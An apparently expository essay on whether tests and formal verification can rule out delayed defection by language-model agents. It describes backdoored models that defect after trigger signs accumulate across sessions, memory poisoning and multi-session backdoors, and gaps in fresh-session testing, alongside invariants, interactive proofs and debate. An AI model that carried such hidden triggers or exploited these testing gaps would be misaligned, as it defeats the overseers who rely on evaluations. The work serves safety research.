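If a model's reply carries a trace of what the model has seen, and the model reacts to that trace later, then it has a memory that lies entirely outside it. Salem and colleagues call this implicit memory. The model can reliably add information to this memory but can't reliably erase it, because an old reply may come back instead of the latest one. Adding information is enough for a late switch to defection that waits for conditions to accumulate.

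To show that this is possible, they fine-tuned six open-weight models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, to watch for eight signs that a business is in trouble, such as a net loss, a tax lien and missed wages. The signs could appear in any order over separate sessions, as long as the model's earlier replies were fed back to it. Once all eight had appeared, the models recommended an invented cryptocurrency in 90.1% to 98.4% of cases, depending on the model. They did so in fewer than 2% of other cases. On 10,000 ordinary prompts, they performed almost exactly like models without the hidden behaviour.

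A tester who starts a new session for each test and discards the replies would normally see the recommendation only if a single prompt mentioned all eight signs. The rare false activations might expose the model sooner, but the researchers measured them on prompts written for this experiment, so they may be even rarer in ordinary tests.

The researchers tested calls one at a time and supplied the accumulated signs themselves, so the figures also don't measure how often a whole sequence of sessions would succeed. When a call had to add new signs to earlier ones, the models got the complete record exactly right 88.6% to 90.8% of the time. If the errors were independent, eight such calls in a row would all be correct less than half the time.

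Salem and colleagues put this behaviour into the models deliberately. They suggest that models might one day develop it by themselves, for example if training rewards consistency across many revisions of the same document, but they do not claim that any current model has done so. The behaviour also depends on reingestion, so the memory would be lost if no reply or trace of a reply ever reached a later call. They consider such complete isolation unrealistic for products in general use.

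### Memory, files and tools

Many products deliberately save information between sessions. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) studied assistants that store facts about their users. They found that a single misleading document could cause an assistant to save a false memory. That memory then affected later conversations where the document no longer appeared. These were ordinary models with no planted backdoor. Tests that start with an empty memory would miss this kind of failure because it depends on what the assistant has stored.

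Backdoored models can also use stored memory to spread a harmful task over several sessions. In *Stateful Agent Backdoors*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models to do this. The models completed the whole sequence in 71.7% to 94.7% of trials, although every session began with a fresh conversation. Unlike the figures from Salem and colleagues, these cover complete sequences, but in both studies the researchers had trained the models to behave this way.

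An agent that can edit files doesn't need a separate memory feature. Even the payments assistant, which only pays, holds or asks, leaves a record in the firm's ledger. If it can read the ledger, it can find out that it has made 5,000 payments.

Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, notes that a deterministic language model with a bounded input is equivalent to a finite automaton. But he was able to run a universal Turing machine, which can carry out any computation, by connecting one such model, Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B, to an external memory without changing its weights.

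The machine he chose has 15 states and two symbols. At each step, a simple program takes a prompt from memory and inserts the symbol at the current position. The model's reply gives the symbol to write, the direction in which to move and the next prompt to use. The program makes these changes and starts again. Only 29 different prompts can occur, so Schuurmans tried all of them and found that every reply was correct. By induction, the simulation stays correct for as long as it runs. (He had to word the prompts carefully, and the method didn't work with every model he tried.)

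So these 29 calls establish that the model will always carry out each step correctly, but not that the program running on the simulated machine will never perform some forbidden operation. No method can decide this for every program, even though the model only ever receives these 29 prompts.

Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, avoided the need for a separate memory by letting the text grow longer than the context window. The model reads the beginning of the text, its reply is added to the end, and the window moves forward by one symbol. The text outside the window serves as memory until the window reaches it. They showed that 2,027 rules are enough to run a universal Turing machine this way, and that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro applied every rule correctly.

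In this design, whether the horizon is bounded depends on the length of the replies. If each reply is a single symbol, one symbol enters the unread text as another leaves it, so that text never grows and has only finitely many possible contents. If some replies may have two symbols, the unread text can grow without limit, and the system can compute anything. Schuurmans and colleagues prove that a window of two symbols is enough, so a smaller context window would not by itself give the system a bounded horizon. Ordinary chat software instead drops the oldest text from a full window, and that text is lost unless something else has saved it.

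### One call and a running system

Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate the model's function from the system that uses it. Let $f$ be the function that a single call computes. Let $m_t$ be everything outside the model that could affect a later input, such as stored memories, files, emails and the ledger. At step $t$ a new request $u_t$ arrives, the software puts together an input, the model replies, and the surroundings change. In a notation adapted from Pulipaka and colleagues, with $R$ for retrieving and $W$ for writing,

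$$x_t = R(m_t, u_t), \qquad y_t = f(x_t), \qquad m_{t+1} = W(m_t, u_t, y_t).$$

The function $f$ has a bounded horizon, because no input $x_t$ is longer than $L$ tokens. But the reply $y_t$ may depend on every request since the first, through $m_t$, so the limit on $x_t$ doesn't limit how many steps can pass before something goes wrong. If $m_t$ can hold only a fixed number of bits, the whole system has finitely many states and a bound exists, but it is already too large to be useful when $m_t$ holds one kilobyte.

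A complete check of $f$ would still be very useful. If a reply can be judged from the input alone, and $f(x)$ is acceptable for every possible $x$, then no call ever produces an unacceptable reply, whatever the memory contains and however long the system runs. The models that Salem and colleagues trained would fail such a check, because their bad recommendation is a reply to one input of ordinary length that contains traces of earlier replies.

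The guarantee does not cover rules about several calls, because each call can be acceptable by itself even when the history of calls is not. Suppose a supplier sends the same invoice in March and in September, and the input in September doesn't mention the earlier payment. Paying is a reasonable reply to that input, but the firm has paid twice. An assistant could also split a forbidden payment of £50,000 into fifty payments of £1,000, each small enough not to need approval.

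In practice nobody can check $f$ on every input, so testers try only a sample. The running system can produce inputs unlike any in the sample, such as a document the model has revised forty times or a memory built up over a year. A clean test record gives no bound on failures for such inputs, just as it gives none for a date that never occurs in the tests.

The function $f$ also changes when a developer replaces the model. Anthropic retires old models, and all requests to them then fail. A retired model can't defect, but a firm that wants to keep its assistant running has to switch to a new model and test again. The new model will read the files and memories the old one left. If developers also train on what a model wrote during deployment, those outputs can affect later behaviour through the weights as well.

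### What a deployment would have to enforce

For a check of single calls to cover a running system indefinitely, the people who run it would have to make sure that:

- **Every call uses the same function.** The weights, standing instructions, sampling settings and software that prepares the input must stay as they were during the check.
- **Every input belongs to the checked set.** This includes attachments, replies from tools and anything that reaches the model by a route other than text.
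- **The rule applies to single calls.** If it concerns repetition or totals, some other program must keep the record and enforce the rule.
- **The check covers the whole set,** either because the tester tried every input or because somebody proved the claim for all of them.

A tester who has only taken a sample also needs later calls to contain nothing that depends on the model's earlier replies, unless her tests included such inputs about as often as they occur in use. Even then, she gets only an upper bound on the failure rate.

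This requirement is hard to meet even when an assistant has only three possible replies. A choice among three options carries about 1.6 bits, so the ledger entries for 1,000 invoices can hold almost 1,600 bits of information about its past decisions. Starting a fresh session for each invoice doesn't remove this information if the assistant can read the ledger.

The firm could meet all four conditions by replacing the invoice with a short form. Suppose the form identifies one of 1,000 suppliers and records the answers to three yes-or-no questions: whether the invoice matches an approved order, whether the account is the one on file, and whether the firm has already paid. That gives 8,000 possible inputs. The firm can test them all with random sampling switched off, and the results hold as long as the model and the software stay the same. The third answer depends on earlier payments, but the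 tests still cover it because they include both answers for every supplier.

But a table with 8,000 entries would do the same job, and anyone could read it. Siavoshian and colleagues similarly consider ordinary code more transparent and reliable than a language model for handling deadlines and expiry dates. The firm wanted a language model because it can read invoices. If the firm uses one to fill in the form, that model again has to handle inputs that nobody can check one by one.

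## Proving that each step preserves safety

The test of 8,000 short forms covers the payments assistant indefinitely because it shows that no single call can go wrong. A proof about single steps can also cover rules about a whole run, such as a limit on total spending. The proof shows that no step can take the assistant from a good state to a bad one, so nobody has to follow the assistant through the whole run.

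The usual tool for this is an inductive invariant, which is a set of states that meets three conditions:

- It contains every state in which the system can start.
- It contains no bad state.
- No single step leads out of it.

The system starts in the set, so it is still there after one step, and therefore after two, and so on forever.

Suppose an engineer looks for an inductive invariant for $D_{1000}$, an assistant that behaves well for 1,000 steps and then empties the account. Its state includes a step counter. The invariant must contain the starting state, where the counter is at 0, and every state that can follow a state it contains. It must therefore contain the state with the counter at 1, and so on until the account is empty. That last state is unsafe, so no inductive invariant exists and the engineer can't prove the assistant safe. If she doesn't know about the counter and leaves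 it out of her description of the state, every step may look harmless, but her proof will be about a system without the counter.

### A spending cap

Suppose the assistant has a budget of £10,000 and approves each order before paying for it. Let $s$ be the total it has paid and $r$ the total it has approved but not yet paid. Ordinary code around the assistant lets it approve a new order of amount $a$ only if $s + r + a \le 10{,}000$. At each step, the assistant can approve an order, pay for everything it has approved, or do nothing. A state is bad if $s > 10{,}000$.

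The condition $s \le 10{,}000$ holds at the start and excludes every bad state, but it is too weak to serve as the invariant. It allows $s = 9{,}000$ and $r = 5{,}000$, and paying would then bring the total to £14,000. The assistant can never reach that state, but the proof can't use that fact unless the invariant excludes the state.

Every step preserves the stronger condition $s + r \le 10{,}000$, where $s$ is the amount paid and $r$ is the amount approved but not yet paid. Both amounts start at 0. The code approves a payment only if the condition would still hold afterward, and paying moves money from $r$ to $s$ without changing the sum. Since $r$ is never negative, $s$ can't exceed 10,000. The proof would be no longer for a run of a trillion steps, whereas searching up to a completeness threshold may take too long to carry out.

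Engineers can sometimes keep the simpler condition by assuming more about the past. In $k$-induction, they show that the condition holds in the first $k$ states of every run, and that whenever it has held in $k$ states in a row, it also holds in the next. Suppose the assistant had to pay for each order at the step right after approving it. It could then reach the state with £9,000 paid and £5,000 approved only through an approval that the code would have refused, so the condition $s \le 10{,}000$ is enough with $k = 2$. But if approved orders can wait, the proof fails for every $k$, because the assumption allows the assistant to have spent the last $k$ steps waiting in that impossible state.

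### Barrier certificates

A drone's position and speed vary continuously, so engineers often describe its invariant with a function. A barrier certificate is a function $B$ that assigns a number to each state. $B$ is at most 0 at every starting state and above 0 at every bad state, and if it is at most 0 now, it is at most 0 after the next step. The states with $B \le 0$ then form an inductive invariant. For the spending cap, $B = s + r - 10{,}000$ works. *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (2024) uses such functions, with a slightly stricter third condition, for systems that a neural network controls. If time is also continuous, there is no next step, so the proof must instead show that the system can't cross from $B \le 0$ to $B > 0$.

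The function $B$ can be a neural network. One program trains it to meet the conditions at a sample of states, and another looks for a state where it fails. They repeat this until the second program proves that no such state exists. *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (2026) combined this approach with $k$-induction and found certificates where the ordinary conditions had produced none, although it still does not scale well to larger systems. *Recurrent Control Barrier Functions* (2025) relaxes the conditions differently, by letting the system leave the set as long as it always returns within a fixed time, but the proof must still rule out harm while the system is outside.

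A finite calculation can also reveal an invariant. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) describes a neural controller for which researchers calculated, step by step, a region containing every state the system could be in. The region for step 23 lay entirely inside the region for step 22, a result the researchers had trained the controller to make more likely. The system could therefore never leave the step 22 region after entering it, so 23 steps of calculation covered all later time. A test run of 23 steps could not have shown this, because it follows only one path.

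### Networks with memory

A recurrent neural network reads its input one piece at a time and keeps some values in memory between steps, so it could in principle count the steps. Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, compared two ways to verify such networks. The older way, unrolling, copies the network once for each step and connects the copies into one large network without memory. Unrolling for 180 steps leaves step 181 unchecked, and the time needed to verify the unrolled network can grow exponentially with its size.

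Jacoby and colleagues instead keep a single copy and use an invariant to limit what the memory can contain. In their simplest example, the memory $m$ starts at 0 and each input $x$ lies between $-3$ and 3. Each step sets both the memory and the output to $\max(0, m + x)$. The proposed invariant is that the memory is at most $3(t-1)$ before step $t$. This is true at step 1. If it is true at step $t$, the new value is at most $3(t-1) + 3 = 3t$, so it is also true at step $t+1$. The output therefore stays below 16 for the first five steps.

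The invariant holds at every step, but its bound keeps rising, and at step 6 the output can reach 18. Every question Jacoby and colleagues put to their software had a time limit of this kind. Proving that the output stays below a fixed value forever requires an invariant whose bound doesn't rise with $t$. If the network halved its memory at each step, making the new value $\max(0, m/2 + x)$, $m \le 6$ would be such an invariant, because $6/2 + 3 = 6$.

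On a small network, the invariant method took 2.5 seconds to check a claim about 180 steps, while a tool based on unrolling had not finished after 24 hours. On six speaker-recognition networks of about 220 neurons each, the method proved 1,919 of 2,850 claims that a slight change to a recording would not make the network favour a particular wrong speaker. The results for the other 931 were inconclusive. The method proved fewer claims about longer runs because its limits on the memory became looser as a run went on.

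Later work removed the time limit. In *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) verified claims about all future time for neural agents with memory in standard simulated environments. Their method can handle several agents at once and covers both safety and liveness claims. They also show that the verification problem is undecidable in general.

Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, certified much larger systems, including a physical network of oscillators with 13,659 variables. They used a separate neural network as the barrier certificate. They don't use the system's equations, but they can start a simulator in any state and observe the next one. They also assume that the system is monotone, meaning that larger values now never lead to smaller values later. In a traffic network, for example,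 more cars now would never mean fewer cars later. If heavier traffic is also never safer, one simulation from the most congested state in a group covers the whole group. Under some further assumptions, the number of simulations grows only in proportion to the number of variables.

So one can obtain a guarantee for all time without reading a system's equations, provided one can set its state and make a strong enough assumption about its structure. It is hard to see what the corresponding assumption would be for a language model, since texts have no natural order that its replies would preserve. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, but this requires separating the variables' cooperative effects on each other from their competitive ones.

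### What a proof about a language-model agent would need

Proving that each step preserves safety requires the agent's whole state and a rule for how each step changes it. A developer has the model's weights, which determine the rule for a single call. But Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, argues that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools to handle usefully. He adds that a proof which treats the computer's rounded numbers as exact proves nothing about the actual model. A firm that rents the model doesn't have the weights. The state includes every email, file and ledger entry that could return as a later input, and some of these are on other companies' computers.

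The engineer must also model the environment, including what suppliers, staff and banks might do after each action. Hosseini and colleagues let the model give a set of possible next states instead of a single one, so the firm could allow for any invoice. A larger set is more likely to include what really happens, but the engineer can prove fewer rules with it.

Finally, someone has to define the bad states formally. "More than £10,000 spent" is easy to define, but "harmful advice" is not. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) notes that whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on many facts about the world, and that people disagree about borderline cases.

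The spending cap meets all three requirements because its proof concerns only a few lines of ordinary code. As long as no payment can bypass that code, the total stays within the budget whatever the language model requests, at step 5 or step 5,000, even if the assistant is trying to empty the account. The proof doesn't show that the £10,000 will go to honest suppliers. The firm could add a rule that money may go only to accounts on file, but it can't write a similar rule for whether an invoice is genuine.

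### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend such guarantees to much more capable AI. Their programme, guaranteed safe AI, has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof or a limit on the probability of harm. They argue that testing alone can't give enough assurance for safety-critical systems. They compare AI to bridges, about a quarter of which collapsed within the decade when built in the 1870s, before better theory reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

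Hatfield-Dodds objects that someone must still show that the world model matches the world closely enough. He would rather directly study what could go wrong and why. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety depends on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the paper, adds in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the model needn't be exact. For example, it can include an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting its value, and a proof that uses only this limit is valid as long as the limit holds.

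This is a good answer where engineers know such limits. It works less well for people. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can model human behaviour both accurately and understandably, so they suggest allowing for a whole set of possible behaviours instead. But if the set includes everything a person might do after reading a message, it probably includes something harmful for almost any message. In the discussion below Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that a model could be cautious enough to be reliable and still be useful. Another commenter, who broadly agreed with him, asked how anyone could make such a model of human psychology.

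The two sides do agree on some of the approach's limits. Ammann doesn't consider it promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain. She recommends it for areas that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates cite such closed domains to argue that the programme is feasible, but cite AI in general to argue that it is necessary. Steve Omohundro, another co-author, accepts that verifying a large transformer directly is unlikely to be practical. He would instead have the transformer supply a proof with each action it proposes, and a simple program would check the proof before the action takes effect.

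Their dispute over machines that make DNA to order shows how much a safety proof depends on its specification. In an earlier paper, Omohundro and Max Tegmark proposed that such machines should operate only with a proof of safety. Hatfield-Dodds took this to require a proof that each DNA sequence is safe for humans, which he said would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro answered that a safety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine makes nothing else. That proof is far more feasible, but the board still has to judge which sequences are safe. Similarly, the firm using the payments assistant has to decide which suppliers to trust before any code can enforce its list of accounts.

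Some critics also think the programme is meant to guarantee a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replied in an online discussion that the specification may allow a small probability of harm, so the aim is to put a known limit on the risk.

Even a proof that covers all time in the model may give little assurance about the distant future of the real world. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a policy that provably meets its specification for $n$ steps in a world model that has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong at each step. The policy should then meet the specification in the real world with probability at least

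$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, this lower bound is about 37% for 1,000 steps and less than 1% for 5,000. The system may do much better, but for any fixed $\varepsilon$ above zero, the bound approaches zero as $n$ grows.

Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest using a system for a limited time, then shutting it down or switching it to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. Ammann describes a design with an advanced controller and a simpler backup. Engineers need to verify only that the advanced controller always leaves the system in a state from which the backup can make it safe, so the check has to cover only a couple of steps ahead. For the payments assistant, the backup could stop all payments and call a human, but it couldn't recover money already sent to a stranger.

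Hatfield-Dodds supports monitoring a system in use, but argues that this would be pointless if its developers really had a guarantee. That goes too far, since monitoring can show when the world has departed from the model. But the need for monitoring does mean that the guarantee holds only if the model is right.

### Resetting memory after each task

Developers can make invariants easier to find by limiting what a system carries from one task to the next. Suppose the assistant returns to the same starting state after every task, and software ends each task after at most 50 steps. If no run of up to 50 steps from that state can reach a bad state, no sequence of tasks can reach one either, so a 50-step horizon is enough however long the firm uses the assistant. The states the assistant can reach within a task form an inductive invariant, because every step either continues the task or returns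 the assistant to its starting state.

Someone still has to prove the claim for every input that could arrive during those 50 steps, including invoices with future dates. The reset must also cover everything the assistant can read, including the ledger. But the outside world doesn't reset, so a fraudster can use what he learned from one task during the next.

An assistant that forgets everything is also less useful. It can't notice that it paid the same invoice in March, or remember that one supplier always sends a correction a week later. The firm could let ordinary code keep a spending total and a list of paid invoice numbers, but the invariant would have to cover both. A page of free-text notes would be more useful to a language model, but much harder for the invariant to cover, since the notes could contain a count of steps or a message to a later session. The assistant would probably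 need such notes for work that takes a person a month, because 50 steps are too few and each new task would have to continue from the last.

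## Interactive proofs and explanations that cover every input

An inductive invariant covers all future steps, but someone has to find one. A tester who can't find one may be able to use the computing power of someone she doesn't trust. In an interactive proof, a powerful prover tries to convince a much weaker verifier of a claim by answering her questions, which she chooses partly at random. An honest prover can convince her of a true claim, but no prover, however powerful, has more than a small chance of convincing her of a false one.

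Suppose a vendor claims that his payments assistant defects on zero inputs. If the assistant is a circuit that reads 1,000 bits, it has about $10^{301}$ possible inputs. The firm's auditor can still check the claim, and the number of questions she needs to ask depends on the circuit's size rather than the number of inputs.

### Turning the circuit into a polynomial

If we ignore the supplier, the short form from the firm's 8,000-form test has three yes-or-no entries. Let $x = 1$ if the invoice matches an approved order, $y = 1$ if the account is the one on file, and $z = 1$ if the firm has already paid. Each is 0 otherwise. Paying is acceptable only if $x = y = 1$ and $z = 0$. A careful assistant pays in exactly that case, while a careless one pays whenever $x = y = 1$ and so defects on one of the eight possible forms, $x = y = z = 1$.

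To turn logic into arithmetic, replace "not $a$" with $1-a$ and "$a$ and $b$" with $ab$. "Paying is acceptable" becomes $xy(1-z)$, and an assistant defects if it pays and paying is not acceptable. The careful and the careless assistant then have the polynomials

$$S = xy(1-z)\,[1 - xy(1-z)], \qquad C = xy\,[1 - xy(1-z)].$$

The polynomial is 1 on each form where the assistant defects and 0 on the others. Its values on the eight forms therefore add up to the number of defections, which is 0 for $S$ and 1 for $C$. The polynomial also has values at points that are not forms, such as $(3, 5, 7)$, and the auditor will use one of these points.

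She and the vendor keep only remainders after division by a prime $p$. The prime must be larger than the number of forms, because otherwise $p$ defections would leave a remainder of 0, the same as no defections. Here $p = 11$ is large enough.

(In a large circuit, multiplying gate by gate can produce a polynomial of enormous degree. The usual remedy is to add a variable for each gate's output and have the polynomial check every gate separately.)

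### Three rounds by hand

The method is called the sum-check protocol. Suppose first that the vendor is selling the careful assistant and honestly claims that the sum of $S$ is 0. He adds up $S$ over the four combinations of $y$ and $z$, leaving $x$ as a variable. Only $y = 1$, $z = 0$ contributes, so he sends the auditor the polynomial $x - x^2$. She checks that its degree is at most 2 and that its values at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ add up to 0. She then picks a random number, say $x = 3$, where the polynomial equals $3 - 9 = -6$, which is 5 modulo 11.

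The vendor must now show that $S$ adds up to 5 when $x = 3$, and they repeat the procedure for $y$ and $z$:

| Round | Vendor sends | Values at 0 and 1 must add up to | Auditor picks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $x - x^2$ | 0 | $x = 3$ | 5 |
| 2 | $3y - 9y^2$ | 5 | $y = 5$ | 10 |
| 3 | $4(1-z) - 5(1-z)^2$ | 10 | $z = 7$ | 5 |

No variables remain, so the auditor calculates $S(3,5,7)$ herself. She gets 5, as the vendor's last polynomial predicted, and accepts.

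Now suppose the vendor is selling the careless assistant but still claims that the sum is 0. The true first polynomial is $2x - x^2$. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 1, so sending it would expose him. He instead sends $x - x^2$, the polynomial for the careful assistant. This passes the first check, but the two polynomials agree only at $x = 0$. When the auditor picks 3, his polynomial gives 5, while the true value is 8, so he now has to defend another false claim. If he sends the same remaining messages as before, his final prediction is again 5. The auditor calculates $C(3,5,7) = 1$ and rejects.

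The vendor escapes detection only if the auditor picks a number at which his false polynomial agrees with the true one. Two different polynomials of degree at most 2 in one variable agree at no more than two points, so his chance is at most $2/11$ per round and about 45% overall. With a prime just above a million, his overall chance is less than six in a million. In general, with $n$ variables and degree at most $d$ in each, the chance is at most $nd/p$. According to MIT's *The sum-check protocol*, the verifier's running time is polynomial in the number of variables, the degree and the number of digits in the prime.

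### How one bad input affects most points

The protocol works because two different polynomials of low degree can't agree at many points. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma makes this precise. As Katz, in *ZK Proofs*, states it, if two different polynomials have total degree at most $d$, they agree at a random point with probability at most $d/p$. (The total degree adds the exponents within each term. It is 6 for $S$ and 5 for $C$.)

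The two assistants behave differently on one form in eight, but their polynomials differ at 910 of the 1,331 points modulo 11 and at 96% of the points modulo 101. Even if the assistants differed on only one input in a trillion, their polynomials would differ at almost every point modulo a large enough prime.

A black-box tester can't use this. She can submit only real forms, and no form has the answers 3, 5 and 7. The auditor could calculate the value at that point because she had the formula, so the protocol requires more than black-box access.

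### What interactive proofs can reach

According to the chronology in *Lecture Notes 22*, Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan found an interactive proof for counting problems like this one on 13 December 1989. Thirteen days later, Adi Shamir proved a more general result, IP = PSPACE, which he published in 1992. This means that the problems with interactive proofs are exactly those that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the length of the question, however long the computation takes.

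This includes the claim that a fully described system with $m$ bits of memory never defects, at any time and on any inputs. To check whether the system can get from one state to another within $2^k$ steps, a computer can try every possible halfway state and check each half in the same way, with a limit of $2^{k-1}$ steps. This takes at most $m$ levels of halving, and the computer has to store one halfway state at each level. For a system with one kilobyte of memory, the halfway states take up about 8 megabytes, although the system has $2^{8192}$ states. The auditor could therefore verify that no counter in that kilobyte will ever set off a defection, even one that would take 38 million years to fill.

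Shamir's theorem also means that a single prover can't convince a polynomial-time verifier of anything outside PSPACE, because a computer can calculate the prover's best chance of success by checking every possible conversation one at a time and reusing its memory. This limit excludes "never defects" for programs with unlimited memory, since a method for deciding it would solve the halting problem.

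The vendor has to do a lot of computation to keep the auditor's check short. With 1,000 input bits, he would have to add up about $10^{301}$ values unless the circuit has structure that offers a shortcut. If the only input were a twelve-digit invoice number, he would have to add up a trillion values, which is feasible, but he could test every number with about the same effort. With the protocol, the auditor doesn't have to do this work herself or trust that the vendor did it.

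Like a proof by invariant, the protocol requires a full description of the system and its surroundings and a formal definition of defection. If the definition depends on human judgement, the auditor can't turn it into a polynomial, because a person can't judge the form $(3, 5, 7)$. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that IP = PSPACE is false for computations that can consult a black box such as a human judge.

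### Debate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed getting around this problem by adding a second prover. In their method, debate, two AI systems defend opposite answers to a question and a human judge decides which one wins. Suppose one debater claims that a computation of a million steps ends in the verdict "safe". It states what the computer's memory contained halfway through. If the verdict is wrong, at least one half of the computation contains a mistake, and the other debater picks that half. After 20 such rounds, only a single step is in dispute, and the judge can check it. That step can be a question of human judgement, because the judge only looks at steps of the actual computation.

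Debate could in principle settle a claim about the $2^{8192}$ states of the one-kilobyte system in a number of rounds polynomial in 8,192. But an honest debater would have to know what happens halfway through an astronomically long computation. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras show that in doubly-efficient debate, an honest debater limited to a polynomial amount of work can still win against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the computation.

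Debate requires a computation that people could have checked in full, given enough time, which rules out trying every 1,000-bit input. It can be applied to the claim that the assistant never defects only if a debater can produce an argument of manageable length for that claim, such as an inductive invariant. Debate would then make the argument easier to check, but someone would still have to find it.

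The theorem for uncertain human judgements also assumes that changing the probabilities of the human answers by at most $\delta$ changes the probability of the final verdict by at most $K\delta$, where $K$ should be small. The number of judgements is proportional to $K^2$. With $K = 1$, the protocol as written requires about 20 million judgements of one disputed step. This is probably far more than necessary, but it shows that a "constant" number of judgements can be very large. The debaters must also predict human judgements very accurately, and the theorem doesn't cover a judge who is systematically wrong about some questions.

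### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

A dishonest debater can also make a false claim hard to refute. Suppose he claims that RSA-2048 is prime. He divides the possible factors into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. His opponent can quickly show that the number isn't prime, but she would have to factor it to find which interval contains a factor. A vendor could similarly defend a backdoored assistant by dividing its inputs into blocks and claiming that no block contains a trigger.

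*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. The prover divides its claim into subclaims, and the estimator estimates the probability that each is true. The prover then has to pick a subclaim and say whether the estimate is too high or too low. If the prover is right, its reward is proportional to the estimator's error. If one of ten subclaims is false and neither side knows which, the estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true subclaim, whose estimate is only ten percentage points too low, so it gains little. The theorem guarantees that an estimator with somewhat more computing power than the prover can keep the prover's average gain from false claims small.

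But an honest prover can also lose, unless his argument is stable. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$. For example, if two-thirds of all studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies do is stable with $\rho = 4$. (An earlier version of the paper defined stability differently, and its main theorem was wrong. Three of the present authors found and fixed the error.)

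The argument that no block of inputs contains a trigger is much less stable, because a single false subclaim overturns it. With $q$ blocks, if the subclaim about each one can be wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, the conclusion can be wrong with probability $q\varepsilon$, so $\rho = q$. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows like $\rho^d$, where $d$ is the number of times the prover subdivides the claim. Dividing a trillion invoice numbers into ten blocks, then each block into ten again, for twelve rounds in total, would need on the order of $10^{12}$ debates, as many as there are invoice numbers. Prover–estimator debate therefore saves nothing here unless the prover has a different kind of argument. The paper suggests machine-checked proofs for claims that depend on every detail.

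The guarantee also holds only on average over the training questions, so it has the same weakness as sampling if later questions are different.

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) objects that debate requires two equally able AI systems, one of which tells the truth. It returns to a single prover and shows that the prover can convince a verifier who rarely consults the human judge, provided that changing a small fraction of the judge's answers would not change the result. This condition is reasonable for many questions, but the search for a single trigger violates it. If the vendor asks a person to judge the assistant's reply to each of a trillion inputs, changing one of the person's answers changes the verdict from "never defects" to "defects".

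### Does every striking pattern have an explanation?

Interactive proofs let the auditor avoid reading a proof that might be impossibly long. A short certificate that she could check alone would be simpler, but most computer scientists doubt that every circuit that never defects has one. If every such circuit did, NP would equal coNP, meaning roughly that "no input does this" would always have a short proof, just as "some input does this" does. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (Neyman, 2025) proposes a weaker claim.

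The proposal starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. If 11% of the digits of $\pi$ were threes, for example, we would expect to find an explanation. ARC applies this idea to reversible circuits, which turn each string of $3n$ bits into a different string of $3n$ bits. Let $P$ be the property that no input ending in $n$ zeros produces an output ending in $n$ zeros. For $n = 10$, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has about a one in 1,024 chance of producing an output that does too. If these chances were independent, $P$ would hold with probability about $10^{-445}$.

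The conjecture is that there is a fast checking procedure with these two features:

- For every circuit with property $P$, there is some advice, of length polynomial in the circuit's size, that makes the procedure accept the circuit.
- For 99% of random circuits, no advice makes it accept.

If we count an output ending in $n$ zeros as a defection, the conjecture implies that every circuit that never defects has a short explanation covering all its inputs. The auditor could check this explanation without a debate or a vast computation. But the conjecture provides no method for finding the explanation, and an accepted explanation is weaker than a proof.

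In an example from ARC, a circuit leaves its first $n$ bits unchanged and scrambles the other $2n$ with no visible pattern. Only $2^n$ chances of a bad output remain, and the probability that none occurs is about 37%. About 63% of such circuits therefore lack the property, but the procedure probably has to accept them all, because it must accept every circuit that has it. Unless NP = coNP, any procedure that satisfies the conjecture must accept some circuits that defect. These could include circuits with planted triggers, since a guarantee about 99% of random circuits does not cover a circuit that someone has designed.

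The evidence for the conjecture is modest. In the discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle* on LessWrong, Neyman reports experiments in which small random circuits with property $P$ had an obvious structure that explained why they had it. Researchers also proved a similar principle for graphs with surprisingly many triangles, but they considered that case too simple to be very informative.

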